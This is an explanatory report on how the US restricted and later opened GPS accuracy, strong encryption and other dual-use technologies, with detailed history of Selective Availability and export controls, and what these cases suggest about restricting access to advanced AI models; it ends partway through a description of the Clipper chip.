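# Restricted dual-use technologies that were later opened to the public, and what they suggest about access to advanced AI

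## How governments restrict a technology, and what counts as opening it

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military (or otherwise dangerous) uses. The satellite signal that guides a delivery van can also guide a missile, and the cipher that protects a bank transfer can also protect a spy's report. Governments have reserved the best versions of many such technologies for soldiers, intelligence agencies and approved contractors. Some of these restrictions have lasted for generations, while others have ended and the public now uses the technology daily.

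Four restrictions that the United States later lifted or loosened are well documented. From 1990 to 2000, the US military deliberately added error to the civilian signal of the Global Positioning System (GPS). The US government limited exports of strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, but had dropped most of the limits by 2000. Since the 1980s, it has also loosened in steps its limits on the detail in commercial satellite images. The ARPANET, a closed network that the Defense Department funded, grew into the commercial Internet.

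Each of these was an opening, meaning a lasting change that lets the general public use a capability formerly reserved for approved users. Lifting a limit temporarily in an emergency does not count, and neither does approving more users. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recounts that the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made room for a civilian nuclear industry by letting private companies see some of the "Restricted Data" that had been secret under a 1946 act. This was not an opening, because the general public still had no access to the data.

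### Four forms of restriction

A government can let everyone use a technology but give ordinary users a worse version. GPS, for example, had a deliberate error, officially called Selective Availability (SA). Under SA, civilians could count on a position accurate to about 100 metres, and authorised users on one accurate to about 16 metres, according to *GPS and the Limits of Control* (Porteous and Kaplan, 2026), an essay on what GPS can teach about governing AI.

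A government can require sellers to get an export licence before sending a product abroad. In the early 1990s, the State Department generally let American firms export commercial encryption only with 40-bit keys, which were short enough that a well-equipped agency could try every possible key.

A government can attach conditions to an operating licence. An American company needs a federal licence to run a private imaging satellite, and the licence has at times limited how detailed the images sold by the company may be.

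A government can also limit who may join a network. Much of the ARPANET's design was public, but a university without defence ties could not connect to it.

Degrading a technology is easy to administer because the authorities need not know who any user is, but users who can measure the added error can subtract it. Civilian engineers did this to GPS. Their corrections were a workaround, a technique by which excluded users recover most of what a restriction was meant to deny them. Porteous and Kaplan point out that the military's separate, encrypted GPS code, which outsiders could not read at all, was much harder to get around than the degraded signal. This suggests that withholding a technology outright is a more durable restriction than degrading it.

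Export licences have a different weakness, called foreign availability, which means that buyers can get a comparable product from suppliers the restricting government does not control. Export licences can also limit what the public gets at home, even though they formally apply only to exports, and this affects what counts as "opening" a technology. No American statute restricted the domestic use of encryption, but the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* (2001) reports that software companies argued it was impracticable to make separate products for domestic and foreign markets. If a firm sells a single version, the export limit also determines what its domestic customers get.

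A government can also drop a restriction because it no longer needs it, having found another way to protect the same interest (a replacement safeguard). When the Pentagon gave up SA, it said it no longer needed to degrade the GPS signal worldwide because it could now jam GPS in a particular war zone. This differs from dropping a restriction that workarounds or foreign suppliers have made futile, but the two can look alike from outside, and both were present in the GPS case.

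### How American export control works

An export control is a legal requirement to get government permission before sending items, software or technical knowledge to foreigners. The United States has had export controls continuously since 1940 and a comprehensive peacetime system since 1949, according to *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, a guide written for Congress (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021). The system uses two main lists.

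The State Department keeps the Munitions List, which covers defence articles and services. Nearly everything on it needs an export licence regardless of the buyer, though there are limited exemptions for Canada and for approved users in Britain and Australia. The Commerce Department keeps the Commerce Control List, which covers dual-use goods, software and technology, along with some less sensitive military items. Whether these need a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. Lehigh University tells exporters who are unsure where a product belongs to search the Munitions List first.

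*"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, published by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defines a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, war or weapons of mass destruction. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the bureau enforces, also cover purely civilian goods, and Commerce can refuse a licence for an unlisted product if it is bound for a weapons programme.

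Few exports need an individual licence. In 2019, according to Fergusson and colleagues, 13.7% of American exports by value were goods on the Commerce list that need a licence for at least some destinations, but only 0.4% of exports, worth $6.3 billion, actually required one. Much of the gap comes from goods sent to destinations for which no licence is necessary. The rest comes from licence exceptions, which are standing permissions to export a listed item without applying if the exporter meets stated conditions. Commerce reviewed 32,993 applications for physical goods that year, approved about 85% and denied just over 1%. The denial rate understates how much the system restricts exports, because exporters often know in advance which buyers the government will turn down and do not apply.

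Because control lists have exceptions, a technology can open while it stays on the list. The decisive rules for encryption, in 1999 and 2000, widened an exception but kept encryption on the list. Staying on the list still matters, because a government can narrow the exception again without a new law.

Which list an item is on also matters. Since 1969 Congress has told the officials who run dual-use controls to consider foreign availability. Under the current test, they consider whether a non-American source offers an item "comparable in quality", whether the target country can actually get it, and whether the quantities are large enough to make the American control ineffective. A company that Commerce has refused can appeal on this ground. The law behind the Munitions List has no such requirement, and moving an item to the Commerce list does not guarantee that foreign availability will be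 considered. When the Clinton administration moved commercial encryption there in 1996, it switched off the foreign-availability provisions, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Even where the test applies, people usually argue over what counts as "comparable". A House hearing in 1969 already included reasonable arguments on both sides. Officials could say that an American product was enough better than its rivals to be worth denying to the Soviet Union. Companies answered that customers bought the product because it was better, and that they would permanently lose the market if they waited for foreign competitors to catch up.

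Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export, known as a "deemed export". "Technology" here means technical knowledge, such as how to develop or produce a controlled item. Letting a foreign colleague read the specifications can be a release, as can a conversation or hands-on training, according to *Deemed Export*, guidance from SLAC, a national laboratory at Stanford. The Commerce and State Departments determine nationality differently, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains. Commerce uses the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. State counts every country where the person is or has ever been a citizen, and any where the person is now a permanent resident. If an engineer gave up Iranian citizenship for Canadian, Commerce would treat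 a controlled briefing to that engineer as an export to Canada, while State would treat it as an export to both Canada and Iran.

The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs, so it treats using a finished program differently from learning how it works. This distinction is harder to apply to services that people use over the Internet. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, from two of its models. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asked whether the export was meant to be the model's parameters, the act of answering a question, or the capability itself.

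Export controls are less effective if other suppliers do not share them, so 42 states, including the United States and Russia, coordinate theirs through the Wassenaar Arrangement. It replaced COCOM, the Cold War committee that coordinated Western limits on sales to the Soviet bloc, in 1996. Members agree on common munitions and dual-use lists by consensus, but each government decides its own exports. Unlike COCOM's members, they cannot veto one another's sales.

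### Full and partial opening

A technology is fully opened when the public gets the capability that the state had reserved, and partially opened when the public gets more than before but the state keeps something better. Encryption has been almost fully opened. By 2000, American firms could sell encryption products with keys of any length to private buyers after a technical review, except in seven countries that the US government listed as supporters of terrorism. Satellite imagery has been partially opened. Private companies sell far sharper images than they once could, but governments still have better cameras on their satellites.

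GPS could be classed as opened, because the limit on civilian accuracy is gone, or as still restricted, because one government has the better system and can switch off the service. The deliberate error in the civil signal was removed completely in 2000, and civilians have had the undegraded signal ever since. But the armed forces kept their encrypted code and went on to build a new military signal that is harder to jam. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) stress in *Sovereign by necessity* that the armed forces also retained the ability to deny the service in a crisis.

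When a technology improves quickly, partial opening can repeat with each new version. Leicht's *Cut Off* sketches how this might work for frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. A new model would go first to national security agencies, then to trusted defenders of computer systems, then to firms that pass strict checks. The general public would get it some months later, often through limited products, and would have it without practical limits only once the next model had started through the same stages. The Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* predicts a similar pattern across countries, with broad access to models below the frontier and selective access to the most capable ones.

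In the scenario Leicht describes, every model eventually becomes available to the public, but the public never has the best one. Whether that should count as the end of a restriction depends on the danger. If the worry is that a model can find flaws in today's software, a delay of a few months may be long enough to repair them. But if the worry is that whoever holds the strongest model has power over everyone else, releasing older models doesn't solve the problem, because the public still lacks the strongest one.

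### Why AI policy has taken up these cases

Several developers and governments limited access to frontier models in 2026, and the people who defended the limits mostly described them as temporary. Just Security described restricted programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI as a head start for defenders before criminals gain the same hacking abilities. Anthropic had said that wider access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The history of earlier restricted technologies offers evidence of whether such restrictions end.

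Porteous and Kaplan view SA favourably because it stayed in place while the military developed other protections and was removed when they were ready. They conclude that a restriction can be useful while a dual-use technology is new, on the condition that a replacement is being funded. The government funded one throughout SA, whereas research on durable safeguards for AI proceeds, they write, "on the budget and timescale of a side project".

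Woodward and Rogoyski judge the same decades more harshly. They consider the encryption controls a plain failure because knowledge and software spread anyway, and they argue that the mere possibility of losing GPS drove Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own navigation systems. Leicht worries about motive, because a government that controls access for security reasons may come to value the leverage and keep the controls for use in trade talks.

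These readings differ over why restrictions end, which matters more for AI than the fact that they ended. A restriction that ended because a better safeguard had arrived is some evidence that early limits can safely be temporary. If everybody had simply got round the restriction, its end is evidence only that control failed, and if the public came to no harm, the danger may have been smaller than officials thought. The same difficulty arises when a technology becomes available abroad. Hoefer separates two theories of when to control a model. Under the first, a model should be controlled if it adds to what an adversary can already get elsewhere, and under the second, if it has a dangerous ability at all. The first theory would free a model as soon as rivals caught up. That may be sensible policy, since the control would no longer deny anyone much, but the model would be as dangerous as before.

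The sample is also biased towards technologies that opened. GPS, encryption, satellite imagery and the ARPANET are famous because they did. Few historians study restrictions that remain in place, and some of these are secret. The US government, for example, has put secrecy orders on hundreds of patents related to cryptography. Other restrictions are public, such as those on the technology for the hottest parts of jet engines, which Fergusson and his colleagues reported in 2021 still needed a licence for every destination except Canada. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among 35 states that dates from 1987, still apply "a strong presumption to deny" exports of the most sensitive missile items.

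The four cases can show how a restricted technology is opened, including who pushed for it, what had changed by then, and what the state kept back. They cannot show how likely any given restriction is to end, because four openings could come from five restrictions or from four hundred. Estimating those odds would require a list of all the technologies that governments have held back, including those still restricted, and nobody outside those governments could compile it. The cases are also not independent, since one government imposed all four restrictions and most of the loosening came in the decade after the Cold War, when its main adversary had collapsed and its defence budgets were flat or falling.

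## GPS: the end of deliberate signal errors in 2000

The US Defense Department approved the Global Positioning System in December 1973 and deployed it over two decades, at a cost of more than $10 billion. Its 24 satellites broadcast the time and their own positions. The broadcast goes one way, so the Pentagon could control only the signal's quality and which parts of it to encrypt.

### How a receiver finds its position

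Each satellite carries an atomic clock and transmits a known sequence of ones and zeros. A receiver generates the same sequence and shifts its copy until the two line up. The shift gives the signal's travel time, and multiplying that by the speed of light gives the distance to the satellite.

Three distances would fix a point in space if the receiver's clock agreed perfectly with the satellites' clocks. It never does, and light covers 300 metres in a millionth of a second. As Pace, Frost and colleagues (1995), in *The Global Positioning System*, explain, the receiver therefore measures a fourth satellite and solves for its own clock error along with its latitude, longitude and altitude. (Their study, which the research institute RAND carried out for the White House, shares its main title with another GPS report of the same year.)

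GPS satellites in the 1990s sent two codes. The civil code was short and was sent on one frequency, L1. The military code repeated only once a week and was sent on two frequencies, L1 and L2, which let a receiver measure and cancel the delay added by the upper atmosphere. Since January 1994 the Pentagon has encrypted the military code almost continuously, so that only receivers with the right keys can use it.

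### How SA degraded the civil signal

The designers of GPS expected the civil code to be accurate to about 100 metres and the military code to about 10. When they tested the first satellites in the 1970s, cheap civil receivers were accurate to within 20 to 30 metres. A report by the Joint Chiefs of Staff then recommended limiting civilian accuracy to 300 to 500 metres, according to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), an independent study ordered by Congress. The Pentagon first set the limit at 500 metres, then announced in June 1983 that it would be 100. Selective Availability (SA), the deliberate degradation of the civil signal, enforced this limit and created the accuracy gap that the designers had expected the two codes to produce on their own.

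Selective Availability (SA) had two parts. The first, known as dither, made each satellite's clock run slightly fast or slow. A timing error of 80 billionths of a second puts the measured distance out by 24 metres. The second, known as epsilon, put false orbital data into the satellite's message, so the receiver used a slightly wrong satellite position. Military receivers held keys that let them calculate and remove both errors. Civilians could not remove the errors by standing still and averaging their readings for a few minutes, because the errors drifted too slowly.

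The National Research Council published a typical error budget for a civil receiver, in metres:

| Source of error | With SA | Without SA |
|---|---|---|
| Selective Availability | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| Upper atmosphere (ionosphere) | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Lower atmosphere (troposphere) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary clock and orbit errors | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Receiver noise | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Reflected signals | 1.2 | 1.2 |
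| Combined error in each distance | 25.3 | 8.1 |
| Horizontal accuracy, about 95% of fixes | 101.2 | 32.5 |

The separate errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the largest dominates. The council calculated the last row by multiplying the error in each distance by 2.0, for the typical spread of the satellites across the sky, and by 2 again, to give the radius of a circle that holds about 95% of fixes. The specified military accuracy on that measure was 21 metres. (The 16 metres often given for the military service is the radius of a sphere that holds half of all fixes.) While SA was on, improving anything else in the civil service would have made little difference to its accuracy, because the SA error dominated.

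### How differential GPS removed the error

Differential GPS, or DGPS, was the workaround. It takes four steps.

1. An operator sets up a reference receiver at a spot whose position surveyors have already measured precisely.
2. The reference receiver measures its distance to every satellite in view. Because its own position is known, it can also calculate what each distance ought to be.
3. The difference between the two is the error in that satellite's signal at that moment, whatever the cause. The station broadcasts a correction for each satellite, together with the rate at which the correction is changing.
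4. A user's receiver nearby, tracking the same satellites, applies the corrections to its own measured distances and only then works out its position.

Differential correction requires no key and no knowledge of how SA works. It also cancels most of the atmospheric delay, so a differential receiver could be more accurate than one using an undegraded civil signal, and often more accurate than the military service. Pace and colleagues put the accuracy of the basic method at 1 to 5 metres for users within 100 to 200 kilometres of the station. Farther away, the errors at the station and the user's position no longer match, and the operator needs a network of stations.

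Corrections go stale, and SA made them go stale faster. The National Research Council worked out how much faster by allowing 0.2 metres of error to build up between one correction and the next. With SA on, the error in a measured distance typically accelerated at 0.004 metres per second squared. An error that accelerates at a rate *a* grows to ½*at*² after *t* seconds, so

0.2 m = ½ × 0.004 × *t*², which gives *t* = 10 seconds.

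With SA off, the clock error that remains is the natural drift of the satellite's atomic clock, about 5 parts in 10 trillion (Δf/f = 5 × 10⁻¹³). Multiplied by the speed of light, *c*, that drift adds 0.00015 metres of error each second. The National Research Council therefore had

0.2 m = *t* · *c* · Δf/f = *t* × (3 × 10⁸) × (5 × 10⁻¹³), which gives *t* = 1,333 seconds, or about 22 minutes.

SA thus forced DGPS operators to send corrections about 130 times as often. This was inconvenient but manageable, since a basic correction service needs only about 100 bits per second. A satellite-based service planned by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was the worst affected, because it had to fit its corrections into the same narrow data stream as its safety warnings.

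By 1995 commercial DGPS services covered most populated parts of the world, with accuracies close to one metre. The Coast Guard, the FAA and the Army Corps of Engineers were planning systems that would together cover the whole United States. Different parts of the government were therefore paying to add the error and to remove it, although the civilian agencies would have needed their networks anyway to warn pilots and ships' crews of faulty signals.

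### Civil access before 1983, and the Gulf War

Civilian use was part of the planning for GPS from the start, according to The Space Review's *The origin of civilian uses of GPS*. The Pentagon order that set up the programme in April 1973 required planners to consider civil users, and the 1974 management plan provided for a signal "in the clear to both the military and civil user". President Reagan is often credited with opening GPS to civilians in 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, but civilians already had GPS receivers before then. That September, Reagan offered civil aircraft free use of the system once it was running, and the Pentagon had already announced the 100-metre limit. The restriction that ended in 2000 had therefore limited the quality of civilian access without ever blocking it altogether.

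The Air Force switched SA on in March 1990. Within six months, American troops were gathering in the Gulf after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and the armed forces had few military receivers to give them. According to GPS World, the GPS programme office had recently held a competition to buy 200 civilian sets for training, which Trimble won. When the war came, the office asked Trimble for as many as it could make. The Pentagon bought about 10,000 receivers from Trimble and 3,000 from Magellan, and Pace and colleagues report that close to 90% of the receivers used in the war were commercial models. Commercial receivers could not remove SA, so officials set the error to zero in September 1990. They restored it on 1 July 1991, then reduced it again for the same reason when American troops first went into Haiti in 1994.

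Selective Availability (SA) gave American forces an advantage only if they carried military receivers and their enemies did not. In the first large war after SA began, most of the American receivers were civilian, so the Pentagon had to lift the restriction when it was supposed to be useful.

The Gulf War also publicised GPS. Sales to customers outside the Pentagon grew from a small share of Trimble's business to the majority. In September 1991 the Commerce Department freed civil receivers from most export licensing while keeping military receivers under munitions controls. Before the change, 50 to 60% of American GPS exports had needed a licence; afterwards about 80% of products shipped without one. The manufacturers had first organised to fight those export rules, so their trade association, the US GPS Industry Council, already existed when the dispute over Selective Availability (SA),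 the deliberate signal errors, reached its decisive stage.

### The 1995 dispute over whether SA still worked

The National Research Council advised the government to set Selective Availability (SA) to zero at once and deactivate it for good after three years. In the meantime, the president and the secretary of defense would keep the power to bring it back. The council's main reason was that differential GPS (DGPS) had already removed most of SA's military value. Russia's navigation system, GLONASS, also broadcast an open signal about as accurate as GPS without SA.

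Pentagon officials did not deny that DGPS worked. They argued that an enemy would use the plain civil signal first, because it took less effort and skill. They also argued that American forces could find and destroy DGPS stations, or jam them, in a war. On this view, SA was still worth having because it worked against any adversary who did not bypass it.

The National Research Council thought few dangerous adversaries would rely on the uncorrected civil signal, because anyone able to build and operate GPS-guided weapons could also run a differential station to correct the errors. The stations were cheap and small, and a crew could install one in less than an hour. American forces would have trouble finding a station that transmitted at low power or in short bursts. The council also said that 100-metre accuracy was enough for an attacker who wanted to terrorise a city. It argued that the armed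 forces should be ready to jam the civil signal on the battlefield, since the signal was dangerous in an enemy's hands with or without the deliberate errors. Jamming would also stop differential GPS.

The council admitted that this plan had a serious difficulty. Military receivers normally locked on to the civil code first and used it to find the encrypted one, so if American forces jammed the civil signal, their own receivers would struggle to start up. The council proposed a new kind of receiver that could acquire the encrypted code directly, which it believed manufacturers could already build. It judged that the armed forces could learn to operate under jamming in less than three years. It also conceded that existing countermeasures against enemy use of GPS were inadequate, but it still wanted SA turned off immediately because it thought SA protected so little.

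RAND's team studied the same evidence in the same year and recommended the opposite order. Pace and colleagues accepted that DGPS was weakening the case for SA and doubted that leaving it on in peacetime did much good. They calculated that GPS guidance would improve the overall accuracy of missiles such as the Scud by 20 to 25%, too little to change the threat appreciably, and that most of this gain was available even with SA on. They were more worried about cruise missiles. They still advised the government to keep SA as an option until it had consulted other countries and demonstrated ways of denying GPS and its augmentations to an enemy. They also reported a political argument for caution, that once civilians depended on the better signal, a president might find it very hard to take it away again, even in a crisis.

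The two studies largely agreed about the technology but disagreed about whether a weak restriction should stay in place until its replacement was ready. The council's case was stronger on the daily burden SA placed on civil users, while RAND's was stronger on risk, because nobody had yet shown that regional jamming would work.

### The law, the directive and the review

Section 279 of the 1996 defence act, whose text is in the *Defense Authorization Conference Report*, barred the Pentagon from using Selective Availability (SA) after 1 May 1996 unless it gave Congress a plan. The plan had to include a way to deny GPS to hostile forces without hindering American forces or civil users, and military receivers that could better resist jamming, with a specific date for each. The ban lapsed as soon as the Pentagon submitted the plan, so the law did not end SA, but it obliged the Pentagon to commit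 in writing to a replacement safeguard and a timetable.

In March 1996, the White House announced that it intended to stop using SA "within a decade", while giving the armed forces time to prepare. It told the Defense Department to develop measures against hostile use of GPS that would not unduly disrupt civilian use. From 2000, the president would decide each year whether to continue SA. This policy was closer to RAND's advice than to the council's, but it added a target date and an annual review.

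In the White House's *Press Briefing by Neal Lane* (2000), held on the day of the announcement, officials described the review that led to the decision. In December 1998 Arthur Money, an assistant secretary of defense, asked the Joint Staff for a plan to discontinue SA. Working groups from the four services, the CIA, the National Security Agency and several other bodies spent 14 months on the review. The last test of the jamming capability took place shortly before 17 February 2000, when the groups reported that SA could be set to zero. The board of agencies that managed GPS took up the recommendation in March. American embassies informally told allies, and none objected. President Clinton approved the change on the evening of Friday 28 April and announced it the following Monday.

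Money described the change as essentially a software fix, and nobody had to alter a receiver. Officials had said it would happen at midnight Greenwich time, but the satellites stopped adding the error at about 04:05, just after midnight in Washington. Eleven reference stations, from Antarctica to Siberia, recorded the error disappearing within a minute or two.

### What changed in accuracy and in the market

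The best-known measurement comes from a reference station at Erlanger, Kentucky, and appears in *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*. The National Geodetic Survey compared fixes taken every 30 seconds throughout 1 May, when the deliberate errors were on, and 3 May, when they were off. On 1 May, 95% of the fixes fell within 45.0 metres of the true position, compared with 6.3 metres on 3 May.

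That is a sevenfold improvement, but most GPS owners could not expect 6.3-metre accuracy. The station had a survey-grade receiver that used both frequencies to correct for the ionosphere, the largest source of error once SA was off. For ordinary receivers, officials promised accuracy better than 20 metres in *GPS & Selective Availability Q&A*. The error at this station on 1 May, with SA still on, was less than half the 100 metres that the government allowed itself.

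After the improvement, car navigation sets no longer drifted a block or two off course and could usually show which of two parallel highways the car was on. Ambulance crews could learn which side of a divided road a caller was on. Airlines, harbour pilots and surveyors still needed DGPS for metre-level accuracy or a prompt warning when a satellite failed.

The economic forecasts are harder to interpret. Dyment (1995), in *The Global Positioning System*, gave the National Research Council projections from the consultancy Booz Allen & Hamilton. From these, the council reported a market for GPS receivers and systems of about $64 billion by 2004 if SA ended, against $42 billion if it stayed. Dyment's comparisons are cumulative and cover North America from 1994 to 2003, so both figures are probably ten-year totals, not annual sales. The $64 billion figure also assumes that SA would end well before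 2000.

In 2000, officials estimated the worldwide GPS market at $8 billion for that year, forecast $16 billion for 2003, and believed more than four million receivers were in use, according to *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*. By the government's account, the market was already doubling every two or three years while SA was on. This fits the view of Pace and colleagues, who thought falling prices drove sales much more than accuracy did and called the net effect of an SA decision on growth unclear. Removing SA did save some users money, since a DGPS-equipped receiver cost several hundred dollars more than a plain one and the better correction services charged $50 to $500 a month. Nobody can observe how much of the later growth came from the decision, because there is no comparison case in which SA stayed on.

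### Why the restriction ended

Money told reporters that the only obstacle had been whether the Defense Department could deny GPS to an enemy in a particular region. The decision to end SA followed once the department had built and tested that ability. The dates support his account. The 1996 policy allowed SA to run until 2006, but the final test came in early 2000, and SA was off within about three months of the Joint Staff's report. If officials had ended SA simply because it was failing, they could have acted in 1995, when the National Research Council told them so.

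However, outsiders cannot check the central claim, because Money refused to say how regional denial worked or how large an area it covered, beyond suggesting that jamming in the Balkans would not affect users in Berlin or Athens. The government also gave other reasons. The *GPS & Selective Availability Q&A* lists the widespread growth of DGPS as "another factor". Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, cited threat assessments which found that ending SA would have "minimal impact on national security". The jamming capability could explain that finding, but so could the fact that a capable enemy already had something better than the undegraded civil signal.

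The workarounds and the official explanation are connected. DGPS pushed the Pentagon to develop regional jamming, which it needed whether or not it kept SA, because degrading the civil signal did nothing against an enemy with a correction station. Once the armed forces could jam everything in a war zone, SA added very little there, and everywhere else it mainly inconvenienced civilians.

Commercial pressure helps explain why there was a deadline. The 1996 policy listed private investment in GPS and its worldwide acceptance among its goals, and James Baker of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration told the White House briefing that industry had shown "a very strong interest". But some of the industry also benefited from SA, which created much of the demand for the simpler correction services and for a time favoured American manufacturers, who were ahead in differential equipment.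 The National Research Council expected foreign firms, especially Japanese ones, to erase that lead within a year or two. By 2000 Neal Lane, the president's science adviser, knew of no opposition to the change.

There is less evidence that rival systems forced the decision. The council had hoped that ending SA might "potentially forestall" them, but Baker denied that foreign systems were a reason for it, and RAND had thought GLONASS unlikely to become a true alternative as long as the United States ran GPS well and kept it free. Europe and China still built their own systems, because better accuracy did not reduce their dependence on the American military.

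One reporter noted that a world radio conference would open a week after the announcement. The United States planned to seek international protection there for a new civil GPS signal, so the announcement was a well-timed gesture of goodwill. Money said the conference was not the motive. It may have influenced which week the announcement was made, but it can hardly explain a review that began in December 1998.

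It seems most likely that civil demand and differential GPS had ensured by 1996 that Selective Availability would end, and that the jamming tests determined when. If the tests had failed, Selective Availability would probably have lasted some years longer, at growing cost and with little effect on any serious enemy.

### What stayed closed

The Pentagon kept the military code encrypted. The National Research Council wanted SA turned off immediately, but it considered encryption essential and argued that the case for it would grow stronger once SA was off. Encryption makes it much harder for an enemy to fool military receivers with a counterfeit signal. It also leaves outsiders dependent on the civil code on L1, which American forces can jam while they navigate by the encrypted code on L2. These protections were part of what made it safe to turn SA off.

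The armed forces then improved the military signals they had kept restricted. The 2000 budget plan included about $2.7 billion over five years to run and modernise GPS, with new civil signals and better protection for military users. Satellites launched since 2005 carry the M-code, a newer encrypted signal. It puts most of its power away from the centre of the civil band, so forces can jam the civil signal with less interference with their own.

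The government also kept the means to reverse its decision for a time. The next satellites still had SA built in, because engineers had designed them before the change, and controllers set the error to zero. Officials said that the United States did not intend to use SA again, but civil users abroad had only that assurance. In September 2007 the government announced that it would buy the next generation of satellites, GPS III, without the feature. According to *Selective Availability*, a government web page, this made the decision of 2000 permanent and removed an uncertainty that had worried civil users worldwide. As those satellites replace the older ones, a future president loses the option of using SA to degrade the civil signal everywhere.

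## Encryption: how US export limits were relaxed by 2000

The Pentagon could degrade GPS because it owned the satellites, but no government owns encryption, a mathematical procedure that a competent programmer can turn into software. The United States therefore tried to control it through the companies that sold it abroad. In 1992 an American firm could easily export ordinary software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. By January 2000 it could sell software with keys of any length to most of the world. Officials relaxed the limits slowly between those dates, and they made one of the largest concessions only after events had made it nearly useless.

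### Why key length decides strength

An encryption key is a string of bits, or ones and zeros. If the cipher is well designed, an outsider's best method is to try one key after another until the message becomes readable. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the work of this brute-force search.

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) began as an IBM cipher with a 128-bit key. According to the Congressional Research Service, IBM reportedly shortened the key to 56 bits after talks with the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. The 56-bit version became a federal standard in 1977. In 1998, when DES was probably the most widely used general-purpose cipher in the world, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine to find its keys.

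EFF's machine was a personal computer controlling about 1,500 custom chips. Fewer than ten people worked on it, all part-time, on a budget of about $210,000, according to EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998). On 13 July 1998 it began trying to decrypt a message that RSA Laboratories, a security company, had set as a contest. It found the key 56 hours later, after trying 17.9 quadrillion keys at an average of 88.8 billion a second. The team was lucky to find it after trying only 24.8% of the possible keys, since an average search covers half of them.

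Dividing the number of possible keys by the machine's speed gives the longest time a search can take. For a 56-bit key,

2⁵⁶ ÷ (88.8 × 10⁹ per second) ≈ 811,000 seconds, or 9.4 days.

The same sum for other lengths, assuming that each key takes as long to test as a DES key, gives:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try every key | Average time to find the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12.4 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
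| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9.4 days | 4.7 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years | 6.1 × 10¹⁹ years |

Lengthening a key from 40 to 56 bits multiplies the work of trying every key by 65,536, which a richer attacker can overcome by buying more chips. No attacker could buy enough chips to break a 128-bit key this way, because a million of EFF's machines working together would need 61 trillion years on average.

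A long key protects a message only if users choose it at random. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Research Council, 1996) discusses a Danish DES product that built its key from eight typed characters. If a user typed only lower-case letters, there were 26⁸ (about 209 billion) possible keys, and EFF's machine could have tried them all in under three seconds.

EFF built the machine to answer official testimony. At a House hearing in June 1997, the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, asked William Crowell of the NSA how long a $3 million Cray supercomputer would need to read one message. "64 bits, 7,000 years," Crowell replied. That may have been right for a Cray, but a general-purpose computer was poorly suited to the task. At EFF's prices, $3 million would have bought 14 of its machines, which together could have tried every 64-bit key in less than six months.

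### Encryption as a munition, and the 40-bit limit

For decades after the Second World War, almost the only buyers of encryption were governments and armed forces, and the United States put all of it on the Munitions List. Until 1983 every export needed its own State Department licence. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain why this suited commercial software so badly. Approval took weeks or months, and the exporter had to name the final customer, whom a firm selling through dealers often did not know. (Whitfield Diffie co-invented public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers agree on a secret key over an open line. He and Susan Landau both opposed the controls.)

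The NSA had also hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on publishing cryptography research. Around 1980, the committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency, which left the NSA with export control as its remaining tool.

During the 1980s and early 1990s, officials eased the rules for products that check identity or detect tampering without hiding a message. They also let banks have strong encryption to protect the financial system. In 1992, the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security to quickly approve ordinary software that used either of two RSA ciphers with keys of up to 40 bits. The National Research Council found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was most likely a political compromise.

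Outsiders soon broke 40-bit keys. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, took eight days to decrypt an order form sent through Netscape's web browser, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. An MIT undergraduate matched that time in January 1996 with a single $83,000 graphics computer. A year later the record for breaking a 40-bit key was three and a half hours.

The NSA long resisted encryption stronger than 40 bits, and even 40-bit encryption worried it. Diffie and Landau explain that sorting intercepted traffic was a bigger problem for the agency than breaking single messages. It had to determine automatically, within a fraction of a second, whether each intercepted message was worth recording. If only a few people encrypt, the encryption itself marks their messages as interesting. But if even a few per cent of the world's traffic were weakly encrypted, the agency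 could neither sort it quickly nor store it all.

The export limit also weakened the encryption Americans used. Netscape's downloadable browser had 40-bit keys, since foreigners could download it too, while the boxed version sold in North America had keys of up to 128 bits. Because the download was much more convenient, far more Americans had the weaker version.

### The Clipper chip and key escrow

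In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a way to spread strong encryption without giving up wiretaps. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) called it a "voluntary program" with industry. It relied on the Clipper chip, a device for telephones that used a secret NSA cipher with an 80-bit key.

1. Each chip held a permanent key of its own. The National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Treasury Department each kept one part of a copy.
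2. For each call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key. The chip then transmitted a block of data that contained its serial number and the temporary key, encrypted with the chip's permanent key.
3. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could record the call, read the serial number, collect both parts of the permanent key and use it to recover the temporary one.

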